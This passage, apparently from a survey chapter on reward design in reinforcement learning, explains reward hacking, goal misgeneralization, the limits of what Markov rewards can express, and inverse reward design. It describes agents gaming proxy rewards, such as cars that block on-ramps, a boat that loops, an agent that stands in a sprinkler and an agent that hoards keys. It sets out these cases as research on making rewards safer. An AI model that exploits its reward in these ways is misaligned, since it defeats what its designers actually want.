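Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more selectively. They start from a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

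In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true reward is for short journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the cars trained to increase average speed blocked the on-ramps. Average speed rose because traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

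A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward does little by itself to prevent a bad policy. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random enters cell 3 four times on average before it reaches the goal. If every move counts equally, the correlation is about 0.98. Yet at γ = 0.99 the best policy under the proxy never reaches the goal, so it does worse than moving at random.

Whether looping counts as reward hacking also depends on the base policy. In the text version of the boat race, looping scored higher than moving at random but lower than GPT-5-mini, so it counts as an improvement if the base policy is random and as reward hacking if the base policy is GPT-5-mini. The strict definition doesn't require choosing a base policy, but it also gives the designer no standard for deciding when a policy is unacceptably bad.

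Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to derive a safeguard. The agent maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ √χ²

where χ² measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation. A weaker correlation therefore requires a larger penalty, and a perfect one requires none.

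They tried this on the tomato-watering game of Leike and colleagues, in which the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy had a true reward of 5.86. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to 2.35, and training with the penalty raised it to 9.17. Training on the true reward reached only 8.54, so that agent can't have found the best policy. The 9.17 came from the best of several penalty sizes, and a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess which size is best.

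The penalty for leaving familiar states works less well with sparse goals, because it also discourages the agent from reaching a goal it has hardly ever reached. If the base policy never reaches the goal, the guarantee doesn't cover policies that do.

Later work uses the same definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that optimising its repaired reward can't produce a lower true return than the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent for every reward that correlates strongly enough with the proxy, because the designer doesn't know which one is true.

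### Collecting keys without a reward for keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that hoards keys and neglects the goal, even though they never rewarded it for collecting keys. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and opening a chest uses up one key. It is rewarded only for opening chests, which is exactly what the designer wants.

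The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show which keys it is carrying.

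Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues something other than the reward. They suggest that it learned to seek keys because, in training, it got keys more often than it opened chests, and getting keys was correlated with reward. Designers choose partial rewards for much the same reasons, so an agent may learn to prefer partial progress even when only the goal is rewarded.

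The return under the written reward distinguishes the two faults. An agent that hacks its reward gets a high return, whereas the key collector gets less than it could because its detours delay opening the chests. Rewriting the reward wouldn't fix the key collector, since the reward was already right.

More varied training may help. In CoinRun, another game in the same study, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run there whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

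*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why some levels reveal an agent's goal better than others. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that also valued keys for their own sake would still open chests eventually, so the maze hardly distinguishes it from an agent that only valued opening chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that valued keys would make long detours to collect ones it didn't need. Testing a Hungry Thirsty reward only with food close to the water is uninformative for a similar reason to the first maze.

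### Tasks that no reward captures

Sometimes the designer can't find a correct reward because none exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for some tasks when the reward may depend only on the current move. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. If the state is only the agent's position, no such reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

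Their smallest case has two states and two actions, a and b. The designer accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states, which are a in state 1 and b in state 2, or the other way round. Suppose a reward makes both policies optimal, and the agent visits both states. Then a and b are both best actions in each state, because each belongs to an optimal policy. Any combination of best actions is also optimal, so the reward can't exclude taking a in both states or b in both.

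The tie in the boat race has the same structure, but the designer can fix that reward by making only forward moves worthwhile. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a task where this wouldn't work. The agent must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether the next clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which its position doesn't indicate.

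Adding the direction of the first move to the state solves the problem, because the designer can then reward the agent for continuing in that direction. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why the extra information is necessary. They list five conditions that a designer's preferences must satisfy for a reward on single moves to express them. Four are standard conditions for rational choice. The fifth requires that adding the same move in front of two sequences may weaken the preference between them but can't reverse it. The designer's preferences in the two-state task violate this fifth condition, because the designer wants b after a but a after b.

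Bowling and colleagues also note that several separate rewards can express more tasks than a single number can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) examines this idea. However, the designer's preferences then break at least one of the five conditions.

Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that could express them, so inexpressible tasks aren't limited to contrived examples. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

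They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them, which matters to designers who reuse a reward. In Hungry Thirsty, [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the task in every layout, and the trouble came from the participants' additions rather than the lack of a shared reward.

### A general argument against trusting written rewards

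The cases of partial rewards suggest a broader argument:

1. Goal rewards are often too rare to learn from, so designers add partial rewards.
2. Partial rewards usually change which policy is best.
3. Capable learners find that policy.
4. Therefore, people should not trust written rewards as statements of what designers want.

Better exploration weakens premise 1, as do methods such as starting some episodes near the goal. Premises 1 and 3 are also in some tension, because a learner capable enough to find the best policy under any reward would often find the goal without help.

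Both premises can hold if the designer adds a partial reward for a weak learner and keeps it for a stronger one, or if the partial reward is much easier to reach than the goal. Verma's model, for example, could edit files long before it could fix bugs. The conclusion doesn't depend on the agent rarely reaching the goal, since a designer who can't measure passenger comfort needs a proxy no matter how well the agent explores.

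In premise 2, "usually" is too strong, though "often" would be a fair reading of the evidence. Potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best, and an ordinary bonus may not either. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't support the premise, because it shows that a proxy reverses the order of some pair of policies, which needn't include the best one. The evidence on how often the best policy changes comes from small, unrepresentative samples. For example, about half of the experts' rewards for Hungry Thirsty failed in the hardest layouts, but few failed in the easiest.

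Nor does shaping answer the whole argument, since it helps only if the original reward was right.

The best objection to premise 3 is that some learners infer the goal, as one language model seemed to do in the boat race. If more capable learners generally worked out what a game was for, they might ignore a loophole they could easily find. But that model wasn't training on the reward, and the smaller models that did train on it learned to loop.

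*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) shows another way to use a model's general knowledge. A language model received a prompt stating that a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, along with some of the agent's routes. It identified a risk that the agent would learn to go to a fixed location. It could do so because the prompt stated the goal in words, which provided information from outside the reward. A learner that infers the goal is therefore a counterexample to premise 3, but it fits the conclusion because it succeeds by not treating the reward as a complete statement of what the designer wants.

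Goal misgeneralization is also a problem for premise 3. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes heads for that corner and ignores the cheese, and the paper concludes that it pursues several goals at once. The agent was capable, but it hadn't learned to maximise its reward in new mazes.

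The final objection is that small grids are artificial. Leike and colleagues designed their games to expose particular problems, so failures in them can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. Size alone may matter less than it seems. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in 5×5 mazes without dead ends. But even a random agent usually reaches some object in a maze that small, so reaching one is little evidence of skill.

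The failures also occur outside grids, as the video-game boat and the blocked on-ramps show. In larger tasks, though, researchers usually have to guess from the agent's behaviour whether the reward or the learner is at fault, which makes the argument harder to confirm or refute.

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in step 4. A designer can easily write a reward whose best policy is wrong, and may not notice until the agent is in a new setting or has become more capable. That is a good reason to check a written reward against other information, but not to ignore it, because the designer chose it with a goal in mind.

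### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, taking into account the environment where the designer expected to use it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well on the true reward.

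In their model, the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as how many cells of grass it crosses. Let w be a possible set of true weights and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote. The agent first works out φ̃, the average features of the routes it would take in the training environment if it followed w̃. The chance that a designer with true weights w would write w̃ is then proportional to

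exp(β w · φ̃)

The product w · φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β expresses how good the agent believes the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's belief about w before it sees the written reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) tests whether w̃ leads to better behaviour than those alternatives would, if w is true. Without this division, weights that make every route look valuable would seem likely for that reason alone.

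Suppose the training environment contains only dirt, grass and a target, and the agent later encounters lava. No written reward could have led it through lava in training, so the lava feature in φ̃ is zero, and lava's weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The agent's belief about lava therefore stays as it was before it saw the reward, and a written weight of zero for lava is not evidence that lava is safe.

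The agent then has to choose what to do while uncertain about the reward. Suppose a shortcut crosses one lava cell and saves 4 steps, each with a penalty of 1, and the agent thinks that lava is equally likely to be worth 5, 0 or −5. An agent that plans for the average value, 0, takes the shortcut. An agent that plans for the worst case assumes it will lose 5 to save 4, so it goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, which worked better when the agent considered the worst case separately at each step.

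"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In one version, the designer hadn't thought about lava. In another, the agent had two sensors that gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. An agent that optimized the written reward as given often went into the lava in both versions. An agent that used inverse reward design did so much less often, and in the second version it preferred targets where the two sensors' readings matched.

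In a harder test, the agent had 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, instead of a feature for the terrain itself. The method still worked well when the written reward used those numbers directly. All the agents did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The same reasoning could help with some partial rewards, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test this. In Hungry Thirsty, suppose the designer wrote [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] for a layout with food close to the water. The best policy in that layout fetches food, as it would under [0, 0, 1, 1], so an agent using inverse reward design would treat both as plausible true rewards. In a later layout with distant food, the agent would allow for the possibility that drinking is worthless in itself, and it might go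 and look for food.

Inverse reward design can't fix the boat race, because it assumes that the reward works well in training, and the designer wrote a bad reward for the track on which the boat trained. An agent that made this assumption would take going back and forth as a sign of what the designer wants. The method helps when a reward works where the designer tried it and fails elsewhere, but many of the partial rewards in grid games already fail in the training environment.

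Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out other limits. An agent that plans for the worst avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The inference requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments. It can also find the true reward only if that reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows true rewards of any form, as long as the agent can start with beliefs about them and approximately update those beliefs. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask the designer about states where the agent is very uncertain. In Lavaland, such an agent could ask about the gold as well as the lava before deciding whether to avoid the lava.

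*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot combines these rewards into one estimate of the true reward. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer could write one reward for grids where food is nearby and another for grids where it is far away. A value for drinking that appeared in only one of these rewards would carry less weight than one that appeared in both.

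The method combines the rewards by assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment, and therefore that the designer's mistakes in different environments are unrelated. This assumption is doubtful for partial rewards. Most participants in the study by Booth and colleagues chose rewards by ranking the agent's conditions from worst to best, and a designer who does this could overvalue drinking in every layout. Each additional reward would then make the robot more confident in the same mistake.
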